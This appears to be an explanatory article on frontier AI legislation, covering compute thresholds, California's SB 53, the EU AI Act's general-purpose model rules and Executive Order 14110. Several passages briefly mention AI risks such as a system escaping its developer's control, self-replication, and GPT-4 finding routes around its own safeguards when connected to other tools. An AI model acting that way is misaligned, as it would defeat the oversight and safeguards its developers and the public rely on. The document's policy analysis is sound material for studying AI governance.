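# Frontier AI legislation written for systems expected within a few years

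## Why legislators write rules for AI models that do not yet exist

Frontier AI legislation places legal duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2024, and members of the United States Congress have drafted several federal versions. Product safety laws usually cover products already in use, but the drafters of these laws had in mind models that no company had yet built and harms that had not yet occurred, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon with a model's help, a crippling cyberattack on a power grid, or an AI system escaping its developer's control.

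Legislating this early is risky because AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, calls this an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too soon may entrench ineffective rules, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

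### Frontier models and training compute

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so the models that qualify change as new ones are released. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adopted a British government definition that had once referred to "today's most advanced models". A later version dropped "today's", which let the frontier move as models improved. The paper's examples in 2024 were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

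*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so the definition does not go out of date as models improve. If a statute used this definition, however, a developer could not know before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on what competitors release. Several American laws therefore use a fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

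To train a model, a developer runs a program that feeds it a huge amount of text, code and images, measures how badly the model predicts each piece, and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the next prediction slightly better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 of them a second at full speed. A single H100 would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 25,000 of them working at 40% of full speed would need about four months. Inference compute is measured separately and is the computation a finished model uses each time it answers or acts.

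More training compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, and researchers have found that prediction errors shrink fairly smoothly as model size and data increase. A model that predicts text better also tends to reason, translate and program better, although no theory predicts which skill will appear at which size. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI* that training with more compute, power and data has "consistently led to better performance". According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a total increase of about 10,000 times.

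### Statutes are slower than models

A statute commonly takes one to three years to get from first draft to legal force, and some take longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. At the average growth rate estimated by Epoch AI, training compute for frontier models grows about a thousandfold in the just over four years from proposal to application.

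California's legislature was much quicker with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), its law on frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But even a year is about one model generation. Looking back on 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* pointed out that GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not existed a year earlier. All three came out while SB 53 was before the legislature.

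Fixed compute thresholds become outdated at the same pace. When President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, no known model had reached it. *What is California's AI safety law?*, an explainer on SB 53 from the think tank Brookings, still described that figure as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. This was already wrong, because Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any known training run. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, also relays the report's finding that the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs go from meeting a threshold to exceeding it tenfold in about 17 months.

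Few legislatures write a law for the AI models on sale and then amend it every year. The alternative is to write for the models that developers will be training when the law takes effect, which requires drafters to have some idea of what those models will be like.

### How forecasts moved

After 2020, experts came to expect highly capable AI sooner, though they still disagreed about when it would arrive. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the combined answer as an even chance by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in their 2022 survey. When they asked about every occupation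 instead, the answer was 2116. The two questions should have nearly the same answer, so the exact years deserve little trust. Forecasts still varied widely in 2026. In a spring survey for Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, and named 2050 as the likely year if it happened. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. One of those forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his forecast later during 2025, from 2028 to about 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have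 changed since AI 2027*. Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

Legislators have no good way to judge whether the AI systems they are writing rules for will arrive in 2027 or 2050. A law that takes effect in 2027 has to be tolerable in either case, and much of the debate over drafting is about how to achieve that.

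### What can bring a model under the law

Legislators usually use compute to decide which models a rule covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at Newsom's request, explains that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, that a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and that data centre operators may be able to verify it. The report also notes that language models and image models use vastly different amounts of compute, and that thresholds may need frequent updating because better algorithms achieve the same result with less. Compute also doesn't measure how widely people will use a model, which is an important factor in how much harm it can do. The report concludes that compute works best as an easy first filter for finding developers who warrant a closer look, as Koessler and colleagues had also concluded.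 *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing threshold rules, found that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference.

A drafter can base the threshold on the cost of training instead of compute, or require both. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so the hardware for a training run of fixed size becomes about a third cheaper annually. A law with only a compute threshold will therefore in time cover universities and small firms, which a cost threshold that rises with inflation would avoid. But companies keep their own accounts, and they can argue about which salaries and failed experiments belong in the total.

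A revenue threshold is easy to verify and spares small firms the paperwork, but because it measures the company rather than the model, it can miss a dangerous model built by a small company and cover a huge company that builds none. The California report judged general thresholds of this kind undesirable on their own. SB 53 uses both compute and revenue: it covers developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. Brookings estimated that this meant five to eight companies. It also reported a concern that companies might arrange their training runs or corporate structure to stay just below the thresholds.

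Tested capability is the trigger closest to what legislators care about. The law would apply once a model could, for instance, give a novice substantial help with a pathogen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use such thresholds in their voluntary safety policies, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, so drafters had a template. But a capability trigger works only as well as the tests behind it, and developers often run those tests themselves.

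In principle, a statute could limit risk directly instead of using proxies for it. Koessler and colleagues point to American aviation rules, under which a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk from a plant unacceptable if a member of the public faces more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by it. Aviation and nuclear engineers have decades of data on components and accidents, but Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates still too unreliable to be the sole basis for any decision. They recommend using the estimates to help set capability thresholds.

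### What the law can require, and when

Disclosure, the lightest duty, requires the developer to publish a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces severe risks, and usually a report on each new model. Incident reporting requires it to tell the state when something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. For both disclosure and incident reporting, the state relies largely on the company's own account. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks that account. Illinois lawmakers made such audits annual, as Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*.

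A duty of care covers the developer's conduct as well as its documents. The developer must take reasonable care to prevent severe harm, and a court or regulator judges whether it did. This standard is attractive because the legislature does not need to know which precautions will suit a 2028 model. But because the standard does not list specific precautions, a company cannot be certain in advance that it has complied. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators put a duty of care into a draft in September 2026, along with a power for the federal government to block unsafe models.

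Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it occurs, and it requires even less foresight from the legislature. However, it works poorly for the largest harms. A company can lose no more than it owns, so once the damages exceed its assets, a greater disaster costs it nothing extra. Nor can any payment compensate people who have died.

Licensing is at the other end of the range because the developer needs permission before proceeding. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a system in which only developers who accept oversight could train potentially risky frontier models, with access to the newest chips as a possible incentive to join. The paper argues that the burden would be limited because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year. The objection is that a licensing office needs grounds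 to refuse a license, and before training it has no model to examine.

The triggers a law can use depend on when it applies. Koessler and colleagues trace much of the danger to a few company decisions, chiefly whether to start a large training run and whether to release the result. Before training, only compute, cost and revenue are available as triggers. Before release, a regulator can ask for capability tests, but by then a thief could already have copied the weights, and the developer may have been using the model internally for months. After harm occurs, a court can examine what happened and may not need a threshold. Most enacted laws apply at more than one of these stages. SB 53, for example, requires companies to publish a report before release and report incidents afterwards, but lets them decide whether to train or release a model. Brookings describes this approach as a way to gather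 the information that later, stricter rules would need.

American drafters must also decide which government makes the rules. Congress can displace state law, which is called preemption. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that two House members proposed doing so for three years in June 2026. By September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

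### The main instruments, 2021 to 2026

- April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act, without rules for general-purpose models.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for its strictest model rules.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's first frontier model bill.
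- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- January 2026: SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act take effect.
- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan publish their federal draft.
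- July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.
- September 2026: News of the Senate draft with a duty of care becomes public.

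## How the EU AI Act gained rules for general-purpose models, 2021 to 2023

The European Commission designed the AI Act around the uses of AI. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) divided these uses into four levels of risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring by public authorities, and required testing, documentation and human oversight for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. Chatbots only had to disclose that they were machines, and most other software faced no new requirements. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) reports that the Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk.

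The proposal followed EU product safety law, which makes the manufacturer of the finished product responsible for it. Suppliers of "pre-trained models" appeared only in a recital, under which they should cooperate, where appropriate, with the company selling the finished system. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that explain its purpose but impose no duties. Kutterer explains that the drafters mostly had in mind models trained for one task, such as sorting images. A company selling a hiring tool could train such a model itself or ask the supplier for the paperwork.

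A general-purpose model doesn't fit this arrangement. The company that trains it does not know what its customers will build, and a customer who uses it to build a hiring tool usually cannot inspect the training data. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-3, a general-purpose model, since June 2020, so the gap in the proposal affected a product that already existed.

### The Council and Parliament fill the gap differently

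The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament each amend a Commission proposal before negotiating a joint text. A different country chairs the Council every six months, and the treatment of general-purpose AI changed with the chair. Slovenia's draft of November 2021 explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France's 2022 draft gave it a separate title and extended some of the high-risk duties to it. Under the Czech presidency, governments disagreed so much about the details that they postponed deciding them.

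The Council's position, announced in *General Approach on AI Act* on 6 December 2022, left the details to an implementing act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts under the supervision of a committee of national officials. *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, explained that the Commission would first carry out a detailed impact assessment and then decide how the high-risk rules should apply. Kutterer points out that developers had a large loophole, since they could avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms of use. The employers' federation BusinessEurope still objected that broad regulation of general-purpose systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

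OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position, and by January 2023 the chatbot had more than 100 million users. Parliament did not adopt its position until 14 June 2023, so it could take account of ChatGPT and of GPT-4, which came out in March. It added a new Article 28b on foundation models, a term Stanford researchers coined in 2021 for roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Developers would have to test their models and reduce any dangers they could foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, or to democratic institutions and the rule of law. They would also have to involve independent experts and document any risk they could not remove. Developers of models that generate text or images would have to add safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted training data.

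Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, compared the Council's and Parliament's approaches in a note to the other governments, *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, and to let the Commission adjust the requirements. Parliament wanted to regulate the models themselves, before anyone built them into a product, and to write the requirements into the law. But its proposal applied much the same requirements to a start-up's modest foundation model as to GPT-4.

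### The two-tier scheme and the revolt against it

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues. At one in the autumn of 2023, they agreed on tiers of rules, with stricter controls for the most powerful models, as ITPro reported in *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. Kutterer traces this structure to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which imposes basic duties on all platforms and heavier duties on very large ones.

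France then turned against any binding rules for foundation models, and Germany and Italy joined it. When the three countries pressed Spain to change course, officials from Parliament walked out of a meeting, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023). Within days, a joint paper by the three governments, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), reached the press. The governments opposed the two tiers and what they called "un-tested norms" for foundation models. They wrote that the Act should regulate applications of AI because the risks lie in those applications and not in the technology.

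The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of legal duties. Developers would have to produce a model card describing how a model works and what it can and cannot do. Suggested contents included the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations, studies of bias and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A new AI governance body could help to write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no penalties at first. The EU could set up sanctions only after an observation period and a further impact assessment, and only if developers had repeatedly breached the codes and failed to correct the breaches.

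Two young companies that trained foundation models, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, were prominent in the dispute. Both lobbied their governments against strict rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022. *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) reported that France and Germany feared too much regulation would kill off European competitors. The two governments also rejected the tiers, although neither company had a model in GPT-4's class. A likely reason is that both companies hoped to build one, and a strict upper tier would have applied to them as soon as they succeeded.

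The paper drew fierce criticism. In Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), a Parliament official said, "This is a declaration of war." Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called the paper a U-turn and said a graduated compromise was becoming less likely. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that an AI Act without foundation models would be a "historic failure". The next day, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, accused the three governments of bowing to the technology industry and called innovation versus regulation a false choice.

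The three governments' argument was reasonable for many harms. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends heavily on the employer who sets it up, and the Act already covered hiring tools. The argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse. Someone using a model to plan a cyberattack will not follow the rules for high-risk applications, so the developer is best placed to take precautions. Kutterer similarly argues that systemic risks are not confined to any one use, and concludes that rules for the strongest models departed little from the Act's risk-based approach. The rules would affect few companies and help everyone who builds on those companies' models.

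### The deal of December 2023

On 28 November Spain circulated a compromise text that kept the two tiers. It adopted one idea from the three governments, which was to let developers show compliance by following a code of practice. But the duties themselves would be binding, and a new AI Office inside the Commission would enforce them. Spain called the office the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models.

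Negotiators reached a deal in the night of 8 to 9 December. Several provisions changed between Spain's text and the final Act:

| | Spain's text, 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which the law presumes high-impact capabilities | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Enough to put a model in the upper tier | One criterion among several that the Commission weighs |
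| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Upper tier only, with adversarial testing |
| Deadline for notifying the Commission | Two weeks after the model qualifies | Two weeks after it qualifies, or after the developer learns that it will |
| Source of the risks a developer must assess | Sale and use | Development, sale and use |
| How the Commission changes the thresholds | Implementing act | Delegated act |

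The compute threshold in Spain's text would have covered no known model in 2023, so it could apply only to future ones. Lowering it to 10^25 brought in a model already on sale. Deutsch reported that, according to experts, only GPT-4 would qualify automatically. Kutterer reports that negotiators had considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26.

The immediate consequences for Mistral were mild. Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state who led the talks for the Council, said Mistral would probably not have to meet the general-purpose rules yet because it was still in the research and development phase. Mistral had already released its first model in September, but that model was small and open, so it was set to face a lighter version of the duties.

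Parliament endorsed the deal on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes special rules for models already on the market when the duties began to apply in August 2025.

### What the final text requires

The rules are in Chapter V of the Act and apply to "providers", usually the companies that develop the models. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition applies whether the developer sells the model as a download, through an online interface or inside an app. It excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

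A developer can also place a model on the market by building it into a system that the developer sells or puts into service. The Commission's guidance describes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

Article 53 sets the duties for all general-purpose models:

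- The developer keeps technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and gives it to the authorities on request.
- It gives companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
- It adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of copyright holders to opt out of text and data mining.
- It publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

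Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information on architecture and use. They lose the exemption if the model presents systemic risk.

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The upper tier can therefore include a model that needed less compute than expected.

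The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when it designates a model. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute or cost of training, and whether the model handles text, images or other kinds of input. They also include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many businesses and people use it. Spain's text of 28 November had listed only parameters, data, training cost and benchmarks. Autonomy and tools were therefore late additions, and they suit AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision.

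Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model has high-impact capabilities or the developer knows that it will. Notice can be due before training is complete because, as Recital 112 explains, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance. Early notice fits awkwardly with the definition, which excludes models still in development.

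Along with its notice, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite qualifying for the upper tier. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in that tier. Kutterer compares this right to one that large platforms have under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for those companies. Kutterer suspects that legislators included the right in the AI Act because so little was known about the risks. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the upper tier.

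Article 55 requires upper-tier developers to meet further duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Under Recital 114, evaluation should take place especially before the model first goes on the market, but the Act does not require the Commission's approval for release.

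Articles 53 and 55 give few technical details. Until European standards exist, developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Those that don't sign it must convince the Commission that they comply in some other way. The code is what remains of the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy wanted, although they had hoped to begin without sanctions.

### Which future models the drafters had in mind

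Legislators wrote much of Chapter V in response to complaints about models that were already on sale in 2023. Copyright holders wanted to know what data developers had used for training, and companies building on GPT-4 wanted enough information to meet their own legal duties. The classification rules also allow for later models, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises whenever somebody releases a better model, so legislators did not have to predict what that model would do.

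Spain's text empowered the Commission to update the thresholds in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and Article 51 kept those words. The negotiators thus expected developers to get more capability from the same number of operations, and knew that any threshold they chose would become outdated. Spain's definition of a systemic-risk model also raised the concern that a model's outputs "may not be known and understood" when its developer builds and releases it. The final definition of systemic risk omits this phrase and refers instead to a model's reach and its effects on health, safety, security, rights and society.

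Recital 110 has the most specific list of expected dangers, which includes lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with finding and exploiting software flaws, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems of control and "alignment with human intent". The recital attributes these concerns to "international approaches", which would include the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, so legislators were adopting other people's expectations more than making their own forecasts.

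There was little evidence at the time for some of these dangers. Kutterer compared the legislation with OpenAI's 2023 safety report on GPT-4 and found that earlier, smaller models already posed most of the risks in that report. One newly observed risk arose when users connected GPT-4 to other systems, which let it find risky alternatives that its own safeguards would have blocked. Nobody had yet observed self-replication. Neither Spain's compromise text nor its explanatory note gives a date by which legislators expected any such ability to appear.

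Kutterer also criticises the definitions as circular. The Act calls a risk systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, and defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A harm that smaller models already cause might therefore not count as systemic, even if it became widespread.

Another difficulty is that the definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the best models improve, while the compute threshold is fixed. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and it is among the best in the world at release. Two years later it is well behind the frontier and arguably no longer has high-impact capabilities, but the presumption still applies unless the developer wins an exception or the Commission raises the threshold. Meanwhile, a newer model might match the best models with less than 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption would not apply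 to it.

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche doubt that training compute measures risk well enough. They also argue that AI agents fit neither the rules for high-risk systems nor those for general-purpose models, because much of the agents' risk depends on how a company deploys them. The study was written for a Brussels think tank, and the project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft. Annex XIII lists autonomy and access to tools among its criteria, so the Commission could place the models behind the most capable agents in the upper tier, but that would not settle who is responsible for a careless deployment.

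The legislators provided for later models mainly by letting the Commission amend parts of the law through delegated acts. The Commission drafts and adopts these acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Spain had wanted implementing acts throughout the law, since these give national governments more influence, but it expected to have to concede some delegated acts to Parliament. Chapter V largely uses delegated acts, as Parliament wanted. The Commission can use them to change the compute threshold, add benchmarks, and revise the criteria in Annex XIII and the lists of required documentation, but adding a new duty to Article 55, such as a requirement to obtain approval before training, would take a new law.

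In guidance from 2025, the European Commission lists the threshold among the parts of the Act that may need to change. Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which simplifies how the rules apply, but they did not change Article 51. The threshold is still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026. By then, at the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the training compute of frontier models had increased more than sixtyfold since the December 2023 deal.

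## The first compute thresholds in the United States and the EU, 2023

The United States and the EU chose their first compute thresholds within six weeks of each other in late 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December.

### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the training program runs the model forward to get a prediction. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this costs about two operations per parameter. The program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

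training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is almost four times the EU threshold but less than two fifths of the American one. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared this estimate with a detailed calculation that allowed for the longer texts in Llama's training. The detailed figure was 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% higher. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

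The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish, so language model training typically reaches 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, they would have taken about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

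The hardware method is easier for outsiders to check, because developers often treat a model's architecture and the size of its training data as trade secrets, while a data centre's owner knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. When all the inputs are known, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues want regulators to ask for both results, since a wide gap could reveal that a developer had left something out.

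A law that sets a compute threshold must also define which operations count. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for particular tasks) and the generation of synthetic training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes counting only pre-training, the long first run on a large body of text, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total at the time and counting it would have required developers to measure again for every modified version. Reasoning models have since made that exclusion harder to defend.

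### The proposal of July 2023

The figure of 10^26 appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a policy paper published a few months before Biden signed the order. The paper proposed rules for foundation models that could endanger public safety, for example by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon or by evading human control. Its contributors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, though not all of them endorsed every claim.

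They did not believe that any model then on the market had such capabilities. But they thought it "prudent" for regulators to assume that the next generation could have them, because nobody could reliably predict when an ability would emerge. Some of the precautions they wanted had to begin before training, so a regulator would need to identify the risky models before it could test them.

An appendix set out several ways of doing this and recommended none of them outright. The simplest was to cover any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". A developer could tell in advance whether its model would be covered. A training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone, so any company covered by the rule could presumably afford to comply. The group also suggested exempting all models below 10^26 FLOP, mainly so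 that small and academic developers would know they were not covered.

Anderljung and colleagues already saw that better algorithms would make models below the threshold more capable, and therefore more likely to be dangerous. They suggested that the threshold could fall automatically by a formula tied to new models' results on standard tests, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation. They also worried that somebody could download an open model trained with just under the threshold compute and train it further. One remedy was minimal requirements for releasing open models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold compute.

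Another option was for regulators to identify the most capable models that had proved safe and regulate only models likely to surpass them, without a fixed threshold. As evidence accumulated, the rules would cover fewer models. But a new algorithm or a better dataset can make a model more capable than its size suggests, so regulators would have to judge which differences mattered, often from confidential information.

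### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order used the fixed number. It drew on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president require information from industry. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, what the order called dual-use foundation models. They had to report:

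- their training activities and plans, and how they protected training against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. The reporting section did not require companies to run these tests, nor did it let the government stop a training run or a release. Heim and Koessler still expected it to put strong pressure on companies to run them, because a company with no tests to report would look irresponsible.

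The order set three thresholds. The general one was 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point, so a developer could not avoid it by switching to a different kind of arithmetic. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, was 10^23. Under the third, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second, and sufficiently fast connections between machines, had to report its location and computing power.

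The first two thresholds are total numbers of operations and the third is a speed, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, from September 2024, mistakenly gave the general threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A developer would need about 100 billion H100s to reach that speed. The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, which xAI was the first to install at one site, in July 2024. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

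The biological threshold had less research behind it. Specialised biological models need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones, so many more laboratories can afford to train them. Their abilities also depend more on the quality of their training data, and researchers had published little on how those abilities improve with scale. Heim and Koessler were unsure that a compute threshold made sense for biological models. By July 2024, outside researchers estimated that one such model had passed 10^23 operations.

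All these numbers were provisional. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to replace them with new technical conditions, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update those conditions regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. By then, California legislators had already copied the general threshold into SB 1047.

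### Why the EU figure is ten times lower

EU officials have explained their figure only in general terms. The European Commission writes that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, officials at a briefing after the December 2023 deal said they had wanted to include important generative models. They did not name any that qualified, and said companies were "best placed to make this assessment". Even Erben and colleagues, who wrote their study for the Commission, say only that negotiators "likely" meant to capture the best models of the time.

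A common estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If negotiators wanted a round number that included GPT-4 and as little else as possible, 10^25 was the obvious choice.

The American order does not explain why it set the threshold at 10^26. RAND, a research organisation that advises the government, helped draft the order, but the extent of its help is disputed. A hostile letter to RAND's president on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024) alleges that RAND played an "outsized role", especially in the section that contains the thresholds. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

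Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, defended the threshold in a letter quoted by ABC News. He called 10^26 a clear way to exclude models that "lack the ability to cause critical harm". He wrote that developers had tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that none of those models would be covered. Anderljung and colleagues had made much the same case for an exemption below 10^26. The number marked the limit of what developers had built and tested, and nobody had evidence that a model just above it would be dangerous.

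Heim and Koessler describe the American threshold as aimed at models above the frontier and the European one as aimed at models at the frontier. They compared the two in mid-2024:

| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| General threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 floating-point operations |
| Cost of renting chips for one run of that size | About 70 million dollars | About 7 million dollars |
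| Models known or estimated to exceed it in July 2024 | None | Inflection-2, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Inflection-2.5 |
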